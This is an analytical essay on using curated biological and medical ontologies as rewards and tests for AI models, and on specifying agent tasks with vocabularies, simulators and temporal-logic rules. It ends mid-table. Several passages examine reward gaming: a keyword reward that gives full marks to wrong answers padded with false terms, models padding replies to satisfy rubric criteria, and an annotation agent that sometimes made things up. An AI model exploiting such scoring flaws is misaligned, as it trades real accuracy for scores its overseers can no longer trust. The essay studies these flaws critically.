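The QOF paid doctors according to a score that computers calculated from coded records. AI developers have begun to train models in a similar way, with scores calculated from GO or a medical vocabulary. This gives curated knowledge a new use while some researchers doubt that people need to write it.

The doubters first point to the size of the job. UniProt has more than 250 million protein sequences. Fewer than 0.1% of them have experimental annotations, according to *BioReason-Pro*, the Arc Institute paper that introduces a model for predicting what proteins do. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases such as FlyBase have covered only a small part of the published evidence. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (Balhoff and Lapp, 2026) argues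 that agents can help link written descriptions of organisms' features to ontology terms, which has taken highly trained experts a great deal of time.

The other view is that curated knowledge becomes more valuable as models improve, because developers need something reliable to train them on and check them against. The two views overlap, since Balhoff and Lapp themselves start from a 2018 gold standard of annotations, and Balhoff is a member of the GO Consortium.

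### Rewarding a model for knowing about genes

In 2025, a team at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, tried using GO as a reward signal. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a small language model to answer yes-or-no questions about what happens when researchers turn down a gene. One such question is whether turning down the gene AARS in a certain line of liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. Experiments can answer these questions but are slow and expensive, so the team looked for other ways to score the model's answers.

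During training, the model writes four answers to each question, each of which gets a reward. The training program then makes answers that scored above the average of the four more likely, and the others less likely. The reward can come from an experimental result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), from a small neural network's prediction of that result, or from GO. For the GO reward, the model has to describe the genes in a marked part of its answer. Istrate and colleagues tried three scores for this reward.

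- Text overlap measures how many words and phrases the model's text shares with the GO entries.
- Keyword overlap is the share of GO's keywords that appear in the model's text.
- Likelihood is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of the GO entries. It is higher if the model would have been more likely to write those words itself.

The printed formula for likelihood doesn't include the model's answer. The program presumably calculates the likelihood with the answer as context, because otherwise all four answers would get the same score and training couldn't favor any of them.

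The keyword formula is simpler:

keyword score = |G ∩ A| ÷ |G|

G is the set of keywords in a GO entry, A is the set of keywords in the model's text, and vertical bars give the number of keywords in a set. If GO has several entries for the gene, the program adds up their scores. The model also earns rewards for laying out its answer correctly and mentioning the genes. But when the reward comes from GO, it doesn't depend on whether the final "yes" or "no" is right.

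The gene AARS encodes an enzyme that attaches the amino acid alanine to the molecule that carries it. Suppose GO's keywords for the gene are "alanine", "tRNA", "ligase", "translation" and "cytoplasm", and that an experiment would show the correct answer to the question is "no".

| What the model writes about AARS | Its final answer | Keyword score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five keywords | Yes (wrong) | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
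| Three of the keywords | No (right) | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| All five keywords and five false ones, such as "DNA repair" | Yes (wrong) | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

The formula gives full marks to the wrong answers but not to the right one. The false keywords don't lower the score because the formula divides only by the number of keywords in GO.

Suppose two of the model's four answers are like the first row and two are like the second. The average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The training program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the wrong answers get +1 and the right ones get −1. If the four answers do equally well on layout and on mentioning the genes, training makes the wrong ones more likely.

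*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes the rbio1 reward as a constraint that grounds the model in real biology. The keyword score can't guarantee this grounding, but it could still help, because a model that has learned what AARS does is more likely to predict correctly what happens without it.

### More true effects and more false alarms

Training with the GO reward made the model correctly identify more of the real effects, but also predict more effects that the experiment had not found. These changes are weak evidence that it learned any biology, because predicting an effect more often at random would produce both. Before training, the model correctly identified 53% of the real effects and 52% of the cases with no effect, about as good as tossing a coin. If it had then predicted an effect at random 80% of the time, it would have correctly identified 80% of the real effects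 and 20% of the cases with no effect.

The order of training also mattered. The model did better when Istrate and colleagues trained it on GO first and experimental data second than the other way around, and adding GO after the experimental data made the model worse. They found the same pattern when they replaced the experimental data with the neural network's predictions. All these tests used the likelihood score, so they don't show how keyword overlap would have done.

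Istrate and colleagues suggest that broad, noisy knowledge helps shape a model early on and that better data should refine it later. A simpler explanation may be that the GO stage doesn't score the final answer, so a model that finishes with GO can lose some of what it learned about answering correctly. Their best model overall used experimental data without GO and reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the previous best method.

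Scoring only the final answer has the opposite weakness. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training models to judge each step of a biological argument, warns that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Developers could guard against both problems by giving the GO reward only when the final answer is also correct, but they would then need the experimental result, which the reward was meant to make unnecessary.

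### Medical concepts as a reward

Researchers have tried something similar with medical vocabularies, mostly through the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an American collection that links SNOMED CT to many other vocabularies. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) used the UMLS to train models on questions from medical licensing exams. A program compares the UMLS concepts in the model's answer with those in the reference answer. Synonyms count as the same concept, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin count as different ones.

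Their score is the F1 of the two sets:

concept score = 2 × |G ∩ A| ÷ (|G| + |A|)

G now contains the concepts in the reference answer. This formula does penalise padding. In the AARS example, the answer with five false keywords would score 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 0.67, instead of 1.

Tanna and Jindal combined this score with one from an AI judge and added a small penalty for repetition. They tested a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 500 questions.

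| Training | Answers counted as matching the reference |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 56% |
| Reward from concepts, without the judge | 59% |
| Reward from the judge, without concepts | 67% |
| Imitating reference answers | 68% |
| Reward from concepts and the judge | 70% |

The concept reward helped little without the judge. Using both together worked best, but the lead over the judge alone and over plain imitation was small enough to be due to chance. Reward training failed altogether on a larger model, which reached 77.5% through imitation.

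Tanna and Jindal put more weight on a second measure, word overlap with the reference, which rose from 0.15 with imitation to 0.20 with the combined reward. But they define a match as an answer that reproduces the reference word for word, which would have an overlap of 1. If 70% of answers matched, the average overlap would be at least 0.70, not 0.20. They probably counted any answer that contained the reference as a match. If so, the overlap partly measures how short the answers are.

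They acknowledge that an answer can name all the right concepts in a nonsensical order and still score well, which is why they included the judge. The judge gives a probability to each mark from 0 to 5, but the published formula rewards the model when these probabilities are concentrated on any one mark. An answer that the judge is certain deserves 0 therefore earns as much as one it is certain deserves 5. The paper's stated aim is to reward high marks, and the program itself may do so even though the formula doesn't.

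SNOMED CT has a more direct use as a test. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) uses the hospital notes that SNOMED International's annotators coded for its competition to test whether programs can recommend the right concept when part of the text is hidden. The annotators' choices are the answer key, so a program may lose marks for picking a different but interchangeable concept.

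### True functions that nobody has recorded

A score based on GO also handles the open-world assumption poorly. Suppose AARS has a sixth function that no curator has recorded, and the model describes it correctly. The keyword score gives no credit for this. The F1 formula lowers the score from 1 to 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 6), or 0.91, as it would for one false claim. Developers who use such a formula to discourage models from inventing functions will therefore also discourage them from reporting real functions that GO lacks.

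The problem is worse for genes with no annotations. If G is empty, the keyword formula divides zero by zero, so there is nothing to reward. A model trained this way would practice mostly on genes that biologists already know well.

Zhang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for scoring AI curators. An AI agent gets the name of a fruit fly gene, a short description, and access to 16,898 papers, and lists the gene's functions in order of confidence. The score is the share of the gene's known GO annotations covered by the first 30 entries, with partial credit for closely related terms. Because the genes have an average of 7.7 known annotations, the agent can suggest some unrecorded functions without losing marks, but it gains nothing by listing more than 30.

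They also removed annotations that an agent could not have found in the papers' text, for example because the evidence was in a figure. The full set has 7,397 expert annotations for 100 genes, covering gene expression and alternative names as well as GO terms. After the check and the removal of duplicates, 1,479 remained for the main test. GPT-5 did much of this checking, with spot checks by experts, so AI helped produce the answer key used to test AI curators.

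### Waiting for the experiments

Another way to deal with missing annotations is to wait for them. Researchers have done this roughly every three years since 2010 in the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a competition for programs that predict protein functions. According to CAFA, the organisers collect predictions, then wait for months while laboratories publish new experiments and curators record them. They test the programs only on proteins that gained experimental annotations after the deadline, so nobody can have copied the answers from GO.

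The predictions have improved. *On the state of protein function prediction*, the report on the fourth round, covers 148 methods and 46,205 proteins over a five-year wait. It found clear progress in all three aspects of GO, though some methods from earlier rounds still reached the top ten. *Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* reports better accuracy than in any previous round. It attributes this to predicted 3D structures, language models trained on protein sequences, and the experimental annotations that curators have added.

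Both rounds also tested proteins that already had some annotations. For these, a program gets credit only for predicting functions that biologists find later, not for those already known. The fourth round's programs did worse on these proteins than on the others, despite the extra information, and the fifth round's organisers still saw a need for methods that make better use of existing annotations.

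Waiting makes the test fair, but the results are old by the time they arrive. The deadline for the fifth round was August 2023, so the latest results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A sixth round opened in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes (Friedberg, 2025, *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*). *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for assessing programs repeatedly. Waiting also doesn't fully solve the open-world problem, since a correct prediction gets no credit if no laboratory tests it before the assessment.

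GO's logic makes it possible to check function annotations without knowing the right answer for each protein. *New publication uses ontology reasoning to evaluate genome-scale function annotations* (2026), from BORG, a research group in Saudi Arabia, describes how Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf examined all the annotations for a genome together.

- Does the genome have the functions that any living organism needs?
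- If a protein takes part in a pathway, do other proteins carry out the remaining steps?
- Do any annotations contradict each other or the species, such as a human protein that carries out photosynthesis?

Curators' annotations for six well-studied organisms largely passed the rule checks. The predictions of seven programs systematically failed them, although a program can do well when proteins are judged one at a time. The comparison slightly favours the curators, who presumably had some of the same rules in mind. But a contradiction such as assigning photosynthesis to a human protein is an error even if the annotations are incomplete.

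### Why GO leaves predictions out

The GO Consortium works with CAFA's organisers but doesn't add the competitors' predictions to GO. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* explains that the predictions are not precise enough for a resource people use for reviewed knowledge. Some published methods were reported to be highly accurate, but curators who examined the results closely found major room for improvement. The consortium wrote this in autumn 2025, and newer models may do better.

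The policy is less inconsistent than it may seem, because many of the millions of automatic annotations already in GO come from rules that experts have reviewed. Such a rule might assign a certain function to any protein with a certain region. A curator who finds a mistake can correct the rule, and the correction reaches every protein the rule covers. Nobody can correct a neural network's prediction in that way.

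There is another good reason for the policy, which the consortium doesn't give. If GO included a model's predictions without distinguishing them, developers would train and test the next model on them, and a mistake that both models made would count as correct. Evidence codes offer some protection, since developers can restrict a test to experimental annotations, as CAFA does.

### What the 79% measures

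The strongest evidence for the view that models can replace curators comes from BioReason-Pro, a model that reads a protein's sequence and other data and explains in writing what the protein does. *BioReason-Pro* (Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts preferred the model's annotations to UniProt's in 79% of cases.

In the study, 27 molecular biologists compared the model's descriptions of 162 proteins with the entries in UniProt. The 79% is the share of cases in which they judged the model's description as good as UniProt's or better. They judged usefulness and quality as well as accuracy. A UniProt curator may leave out a plausible mechanism that nobody has demonstrated, and a reader may reasonably prefer a description that includes it, even if the mechanism is false.

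The figure also comes from an early version of the model, which had learned by imitating about 130,000 explanations written by GPT-5. Fallahpour and colleagues then trained it further with a reward for predicting the right GO terms. The biologists rated this second version's descriptions as good as UniProt's or better in 73% of cases. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the GO reward made biologists like the descriptions more.

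| Measure | Before the GO reward | After the GO reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with recorded GO terms (1 is perfect) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| AI judge's average mark out of 10 | 7.65 | 8.03 |
| Biologists' average mark out of 10 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| As good as UniProt or better | 79% | 73% |

The AI judge and the biologists disagreed about which version was better. The judge's reference answer included the protein's GO terms, so it's not surprising that it favoured the version trained to match those terms. A reviewer from Arcadia Science, commenting on *BioReason-Pro*, said the judge might also be biased because it was GPT-5.1 and a closely related model had written the training explanations.

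Judging by the biologists' comments, the first version gave more detail about mechanisms but sometimes named the wrong enzyme or reversed the direction of a pathway. The second was more cautious and invented less. That could be a good trade for a database, even if readers find the result less interesting.

A GO reward can miss correct details, as one of the model's successes shows. The protein eEFSec helps cells add selenocysteine, a rare amino acid, to new proteins. BioReason-Pro correctly described it as recognising only the molecule that carries selenocysteine, but GO has no term for that specific function, so even a perfect match with GO would leave it out. The first version also named the protein's main partner, SBP2, which experiments had already confirmed. Fallahpour and colleagues call this a new prediction from the sequence, though the language model inside BioReason-Pro could have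 learned it from published papers.

BioReason-Pro depends on curators too. Its training data covered 133,492 proteins with experimental GO annotations, and its developers list the cost of producing more annotations as a limitation. It also does poorly on very short proteins and those without recognisable parts, which are among the proteins curators would most want help with.

### Who reads the next paper

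AI agents may take over much of the reading even if curated knowledge remains the standard. The GO Consortium already has an agent that helps draft terms. *Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations*, a presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a 2025 system that examines every annotation for a gene and recommends keeping, changing or removing it, with reasons. In early tests, the system found annotations that needed an expert's attention, but it sometimes made things up.

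Agents can also be inconsistent. *Benchmarking Agentic Large Language Models for Complex Protein-Set Functional Annotation* ran the same agents on the same proteins several times, and one agent put no proteins in the "high" category on one run and 12 on another. The SNOMED CT coding studies found that human curators disagree too, but curators can explain their decisions to each other and agree on a rule for next time.

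Agents can also use curated databases to check their own work. AZBio's *NIH researchers develop AI agent that improves accuracy of gene set analysis* describes GeneAgent, which checks each of its claims about a group of genes against expert-curated databases and labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted. A claim missing from the databases may still be true.

So the evidence favours using models to suggest annotations, and testing them against a set of experimental annotations that the models didn't write. That set has to keep growing, because CAFA can only test predictions on proteins that someone has newly annotated. If the curators at FlyBase and similar databases lose their jobs, agents might read the new papers instead, but someone would still have to check a sample of the agents' work against the papers.

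## Whether agent tasks have a stable vocabulary

Specifying tasks for AI agents the way curators specified diseases and gene functions first requires terms that keep their meaning from one use to the next. SNOMED CT can use one concept for heart attacks in Lyon and Leeds because they are the same kind of event, but two requests to "tidy up the budget" may have much less in common.

Agent tasks could have a stable vocabulary if most work is repetitive. Offices pay invoices, arrange travel and schedule meetings every day. A team could define "pay an invoice" once, including the conditions for success, and everyone else could reuse the definition. Unusual tasks could be specified by combining familiar ones, as SNOMED CT's users can express a rare diagnosis by combining common concepts.

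On the doubtful view, the part of a task that recurs is the part that is easy to specify. What makes a result good depends on the person and the occasion, which a shared list of tasks leaves out. For example, a tenant and a bank may both ask for a summary of the same lease, but the tenant wants to know when the rent can go up, and the bank wants to know what happens if the tenant stops paying. "Summarise a contract" describes both requests, though a good summary for one could be useless to the other.

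Both views are probably right about some tasks. Three tests can help to sort them.

- Recurrence: the same terms appear in many tasks, so defining a term once saves work later.
- Agreement: two authors who describe the same task separately choose the same terms and mean the same thing by them.
- Checkability: a program can tell whether the result satisfies the terms.

SNOMED CT does well on recurrence and moderately well on agreement. It doesn't need checkability, because a doctor decides whether the patient has the disease. Developers who want to train or score agents on thousands of tasks need checkability unless they pay people to mark every result.

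### Household chores in logic

The closest attempt at a task vocabulary comes from robotics. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define 1,000 everyday activities for robots in a simulated world. They collected activities from surveys of how people spend their time and from the how-to website WikiHow, and removed those they couldn't simulate. They then asked 1,461 people how much they would want a robot to do each of the 2,090 that remained. Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top and playing games near the bottom.

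The definitions are in a language called BDDL, which *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced with an earlier set of 100 activities. Its basic statements, called predicates, such as "cooked(apple)" or "ontop(apple, table)", are true or false of one or two objects. The start conditions are a list of predicates that hold when the robot begins. The goal is a formula that must be true at the end, and it can combine predicates using "and", "or", "not" and "if", as well as "every" and "some".

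BDDL takes most of its object names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The name "table.n.02" refers to the piece of furniture, which distinguishes it from a table of figures. WordNet also has is-a relations, so a task author can ask for five pieces of "edible fruit" and the simulator can supply any mixture of apples and bananas. A hospital's stroke alert uses SNOMED CT's hierarchy in the same way.

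One activity is storing Halloween decorations in a cabinet. In plain notation, its goal is:

for every decoration d: inside(d, cabinet)

In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the decorations are two pumpkins, which the robot has to put in a drawer. The simulator tracks where everything is, so a program can check the goal without human help.

BDDL describes only states of the world, not actions, so the robot can pick up either pumpkin first and use either hand. This solves part of the problem with open-ended tasks, because nobody has to list the acceptable methods. But the goal covers only the pumpkins and the cabinet. A robot that stored both pumpkins, left the drawer open and knocked over a lamp would get full marks. Li and colleagues measured how far robots displaced objects in one activity, but reported this separately from success.

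Some of the predicates sound as vague as "reasonable", but the designers made them checkable by choosing thresholds. A container counts as filled when liquid takes up at least half its volume. A chicken leg is cooked at 74°C. In the earlier set, opening a window a crack could change it from "not open" to "open" and complete the task. Li and colleagues therefore made "open" and "closed" separate predicates, so a window can be neither. They did the same with "filled" and "empty", and when an author writes "not filled", the software treats it as "empty". They admit this is a strong assumption about what people mean.

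### Who wrote the definitions

People with no special training in robotics wrote the definitions. For each activity, crowdworkers first found five WikiHow articles, and the team extracted the objects mentioned in them. Crowdworkers matched the objects to WordNet, and people and the language model GPT-3 recorded their properties, such as whether they can be cooked. Finally, an annotator assembled the start conditions and the goal in a visual editor, which enforced rules to keep the definition solvable.

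The results on recurrence are mixed. WordNet supplied 1,538 of the 2,964 most specific kinds of object, and the team had to create the other 48%. Many of the new entries, such as half an apricot or a separate bottle for each liquid, exist only for use in the simulator. Most objects appear in only a few activities.

Movements recur much more. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, used 50 of the activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 34 kinds of skill in the annotated human demonstrations for 2025 and 35 in those for 2026, so doubling the number of activities added only one. This is good evidence for the hopeful view, though skills such as picking up an object or opening a door are closer to steps than to tasks.

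Agreement between writers is untested, because the team collected only one definition per activity. Reviewers rated the definitions 4.98 out of 5 on average for reasonableness, but they were judging someone else's work. One writer might define storing decorations as getting them into the cabinet, while another might also require a closed drawer, and a reviewer could give both definitions full marks. The panel that reviewed the two rheumatologists' SNOMED CT codes likewise accepted nearly all of them, although the two had often chosen different codes.

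The activities that Li and colleagues removed before the survey also matter. They give these reasons and examples.

| Why the activity was unsuitable | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It needs physics or chemistry that the simulator lacks | Making soap |
| It involves creating or consuming media | Reading a book |
| It takes more than a day | Drying seeds overnight |
| It depends on senses other than sight | Sweetening food |
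| It needs an arrangement too fine for BDDL | Setting up a nativity scene |
| It depends on a particular brand | Spraying Windex |
| It involves other people or live animals | Asking for a raise |

Better simulators could make it possible to restore the soap activity. The food and raise activities are harder to restore, because whether food is sweet enough depends on the person eating it, and a good way to ask for a raise depends on the boss. So the remaining activities were partly selected for being easy to check. Much office work involves writing for other people or dealing with them, which makes it more like the excluded activities than like storing pumpkins.

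### How the robots scored

The competition ranks robots by a Q-score. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, it is the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies:

Q = conditions satisfied ÷ conditions in the goal

A robot that stores one of two pumpkins gets 0.5. If the goal allows alternatives, the program uses the one the robot came closest to meeting. The robot fully succeeds only if it meets every condition.

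| Competition | Tasks | Winner's Q-score on hidden versions of the tasks | Full success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |

Easier new tasks can't explain all of this improvement, because scores also rose on the original 50 tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 winners' next entry, which came only ninth but raised their score on those tasks from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the organisers had shortened the time limit. The second-placed team, He and colleagues, scored 0.588 on the same tasks in its own tests.

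General-purpose language models can work towards these goals too. In a test by Larchenko and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 on 14 tasks, while their specially trained robot model averaged 0.108. The team had picked tasks on which the agent did better in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. But in another team's test, cited by He and colleagues, an Astra agent attempted all 100 tasks once each and completed 37%.

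Even when a program can check whether a goal was met, someone still has to decide which attempts count. He et al. fully completed 41% of the hidden tasks. Their success rate on the public ones would have been 79.5% if they had kept the best result for each version from all their past tests. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids this selection, and its organisers rerun the leading entries on hidden versions. The precaution seems worthwhile, since *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% full success on the public versions for a system called A²-MEAS, but the official results give 32.0% on the hidden ones.

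BDDL clearly passes the checkability test for the chores it covers, since the organisers can score 2,000 hidden attempts by one team against goals that lay people wrote. Most attempts still fail, but because of the robots rather than the vocabulary.

### O*NET names the work

The obvious source of a vocabulary for office work is O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It covers more than 900 occupations and has roughly 19,000 task statements, such as "make travel arrangements for executives" for an executive assistant. O*NET also groups the statements into about 2,000 more general activities. Many of these appear in several occupations, which is an encouraging sign that tasks recur.

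*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI used O*NET's task lists to find occupations with little physical work, and the test's tasks cover most of the official work activities for those occupations.

Patwardhan and colleagues could use O*NET to choose which kinds of work to include, but not to judge the results. It records how important and how frequent a task is, but has no standard for judging whether, for example, an assistant arranged a trip well. They therefore built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared the models' results with a professional's and chose the better one. Two experts made the same choice about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with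 the experts about 66% of the time. Both figures are well short of the certainty with which a simulator can determine where an object is.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from another 36 O*NET occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager. The typical task has six source files, compared with one in GDPval. Each task also needed its own rubric, a list of points for the grader to check, which O*NET does not supply.

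A task's name covers what many requests have in common, but whether a result is good often depends on details that differ between them, such as the client, the budget or the contents of the files. An author had to decide what counted as a refill even for the Taiwanese rule on early refills, which came from a single insurer. An office worker's instructions are usually much shorter than that rule.

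### "Book the cheapest reasonable flight"

Suppose Ana works in Madrid and has a meeting in Berlin at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. She asks an AI agent to "book the cheapest reasonable flight".

| Part of the request | What a shared vocabulary can fix | What somebody still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airport | BER is Berlin's airport | Nothing, if the city has only one |
| Date | Tuesday's date in a standard format | Whether she could fly on Monday |
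| Fare | The amount, the currency and what the price includes | Whether she needs to take a suitcase |
| Cheapest | The lowest fare in a list | Which airlines and websites to search |
| Reasonable | Nothing | Everything |

The first four rows are mostly manageable. Programs already exchange airport codes, dates and fares millions of times a day. Airport codes are less permanent than SNOMED CT's identifiers, since IST moved from Istanbul's old main airport to its new one in 2019, but an agent booking next week's flight can ignore that.

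"Reasonable" needs a definition. A first attempt might say that a flight is reasonable if it

- leaves at 6 a.m. or later,
- lands at least two hours before the meeting, and
- has no more than one stop.

The agent finds three flights.

| Flight | Fare | Leaves | Lands | Stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €70 | 5:40 | 8:45 | None |
| B | €125 | 6:20 | 11:50 | One, with 35 minutes to change planes |
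| C | €210 | 7:10 | 10:15 | None |

The definition excludes A, so the agent books B. If the first plane is late, Ana misses her connection and probably the meeting. The author can add a rule requiring at least an hour between flights, and the agent will then book C for €210. But Ana might have been glad to leave 90 minutes earlier and save €140 by taking A, which the definition excluded because of a 20-minute difference.

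Strict limits cause this kind of trouble, so the author might put a price on inconvenience instead:

cost = fare + a × hours of travel + b, if the flight leaves before 6 a.m.

The agent now chooses the flight with the lowest cost. A and C take equally long, so A is better than C unless b is more than €140. The choice between them therefore depends on whether Ana would pay €140 to avoid the early start. She might if she has a small child at home or is presenting at the meeting, but she might not if the money is her own. Two authors would probably choose different values for b, and Ana might choose a different one next month.

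"Reasonable" therefore fails the agreement test, though it passes the checkability test once somebody picks the numbers. This is risky because a program can check those numbers perfectly, and a developer could train an agent to satisfy them, even if they don't match what Ana wants.

Many employers already have travel policies, which supports the case for shared vocabularies. "Reasonable under the company's travel policy" can mean the same thing for every employee, and a program can check much of it. This is probably good enough for routine trips. But the policy defines what Ana's employer will pay for, which may include several flights she would hate, and other companies will have different policies.

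The agent could also show Ana flights A and C and ask which she prefers. Then nobody has to define "reasonable" in advance. The specification only has to require the agent to get her approval before paying.

### Rules about the order of steps

Researchers have made more progress with rules of this sort. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal specification and verification for language-model agents, reports that temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, has become the dominant specification language. The survey lists six systems that use the best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), whose main operators are X (next), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses LTL to check records of what agents did.

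Ana's rule might be:

(¬pay) U approve

This says that the agent does not pay until Ana approves. But under the standard definition of "until", the approval must come at some point. If Ana rejects every flight and the agent correctly buys nothing, it has still broken the rule. The author has to allow for that case:

((¬pay) U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

Now the agent either waits for approval or never pays. The rule still allows the agent to pay for the €210 flight after Ana approves the €70 one, or to pay twice. A better rule would link each payment to one approved fare, but that is awkward to write in basic LTL, which has no variables.

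*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that translates a developer's rules into first-order logic, a richer logic that has variables. It applies the rules while the model generates its next action, so the model can't produce one that breaks them. On several benchmarks, agents obeyed the rules in 100% of cases and completed at least as many tasks as they did with other safeguards.

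That result is impressive for anyone who has the right rules, though a program that blocks violations in advance should score close to 100%. The figure covers only the rules that somebody wrote, and it doesn't measure how much of a company's policy such rules can express. "Get approval before paying" is easy to write as a rule, but "choose a reasonable flight" can't become one until somebody supplies the numbers that define "reasonable".

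LTL also supplies only the grammar. Specifications share words such as "until" and "always", but each company has to connect "approve" to its own systems, where it might mean a button click, an email that says "fine, go ahead" or a manager's signature. This is the curly braces problem again. If an agent mistakes a polite reply for approval, it will break the rule and the program won't detect the violation.

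Language models can help with the writing. Agent-C's developers found that models could generate rules from policies in ordinary language. The *EAI Report* describes a 2025 competition that tested models on tasks including interpreting goals in BEHAVIOR and another household simulator. A model may well translate "ask me before you pay" correctly, but it can't find the value of b by translating "book the cheapest reasonable flight", because Ana's request doesn't contain it.

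## Whether task specifications can be funded, reviewed and kept correct

AI developers have much more money for writing specifications than curators have ever had for ontologies. Mercor, a company whose contractors help train and test AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That is 44 times what SNOMED International spent in all of 2023. But SNOMED CT and GO also needed budgets that lasted, and they relied on outsiders to report mistakes. AI developers' budgets for specifications are less likely to last, and they get less help from outsiders in finding mistakes.

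### Where the money goes

About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese report on the same documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*), Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and researchers. That comes to roughly $410 million in six months. Investors put another $750 million into the company in November (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), so they seem to expect the demand to last.

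The developers' own budgets are harder to establish. ForkLog, a news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and training environments, rising to $8 billion by 2030. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop, where an agent attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Shafaq News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Both reports describe plans, so the companies may have spent more or less.

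Other estimates cover more than specifications. The six largest Chinese developers pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in one year, according to *Feeding the machine*. Adding all these figures together could count the same money twice, because a developer's spending is often a supplier's revenue.

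Much of this money probably pays for new tasks rather than for maintaining old ones. In training like rbio1's, which compares a model's attempts with each other, a task becomes useless once every attempt gets full marks, and the developer needs a harder one. A training task from 2024 may already be too easy, whereas GO annotations made in 2005 may still be useful. So the spending could continue for decades without paying anyone to maintain a particular specification for more than a year or two.

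Demand for agent tasks also comes from a few customers. The Chinese report says that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. GO depends on a few funders too, but its terms and annotations would remain public if they stopped paying, whereas private tasks don't become available to anyone else when a developer stops paying for them.

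### How 262 physicians wrote a marking scheme

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a good example of what experts can specify. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score for a reply is:

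score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose someone writes that their father has crushing chest pain and asks which antacid to buy. A physician might write these four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains which symptoms suggest a heart attack | +5 | No | Yes |
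| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 13 ÷ 18 = 72% | 0 ÷ 18 = 0% |

Developers use a language model to grade each reply against each criterion, so they can score qualities, such as plain language, that a household simulator couldn't check.

OpenAI tested agreement on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and used each one in a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it belonged there. A model's marking agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. But the test left out most of the criteria, which physicians had written for single conversations.

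The 48,562 criteria average nearly ten per conversation. A hospital can use the SNOMED CT concept for a heart attack in every patient's record, but most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. A large developer can still afford them. If each criterion took ten minutes to write and a physician earned $150 an hour, the set would have cost about $1.2 million.

The survey reports that the best models doubled their average score within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower. Models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask the user for more information. The models it covers are now old, but a newer model's high average can still include dangerous replies.

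A model trained on these scores could also learn to fill every reply with advice in case a criterion rewarded some of it. This is a milder form of the weakness in the keyword rewards. Negative criteria discourage bad advice only if a physician thought of it beforehand.

### Who can correct a mistake

OpenAI published the HealthBench criteria, so a doctor who disagrees with one can at least read it. Most people have no access to the tasks that developers buy for training.

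| | Who can read it | Who can dispute an entry | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene Ontology | Anyone | Anyone, in a public issue tracker | GO's editors and curators, after public discussion |
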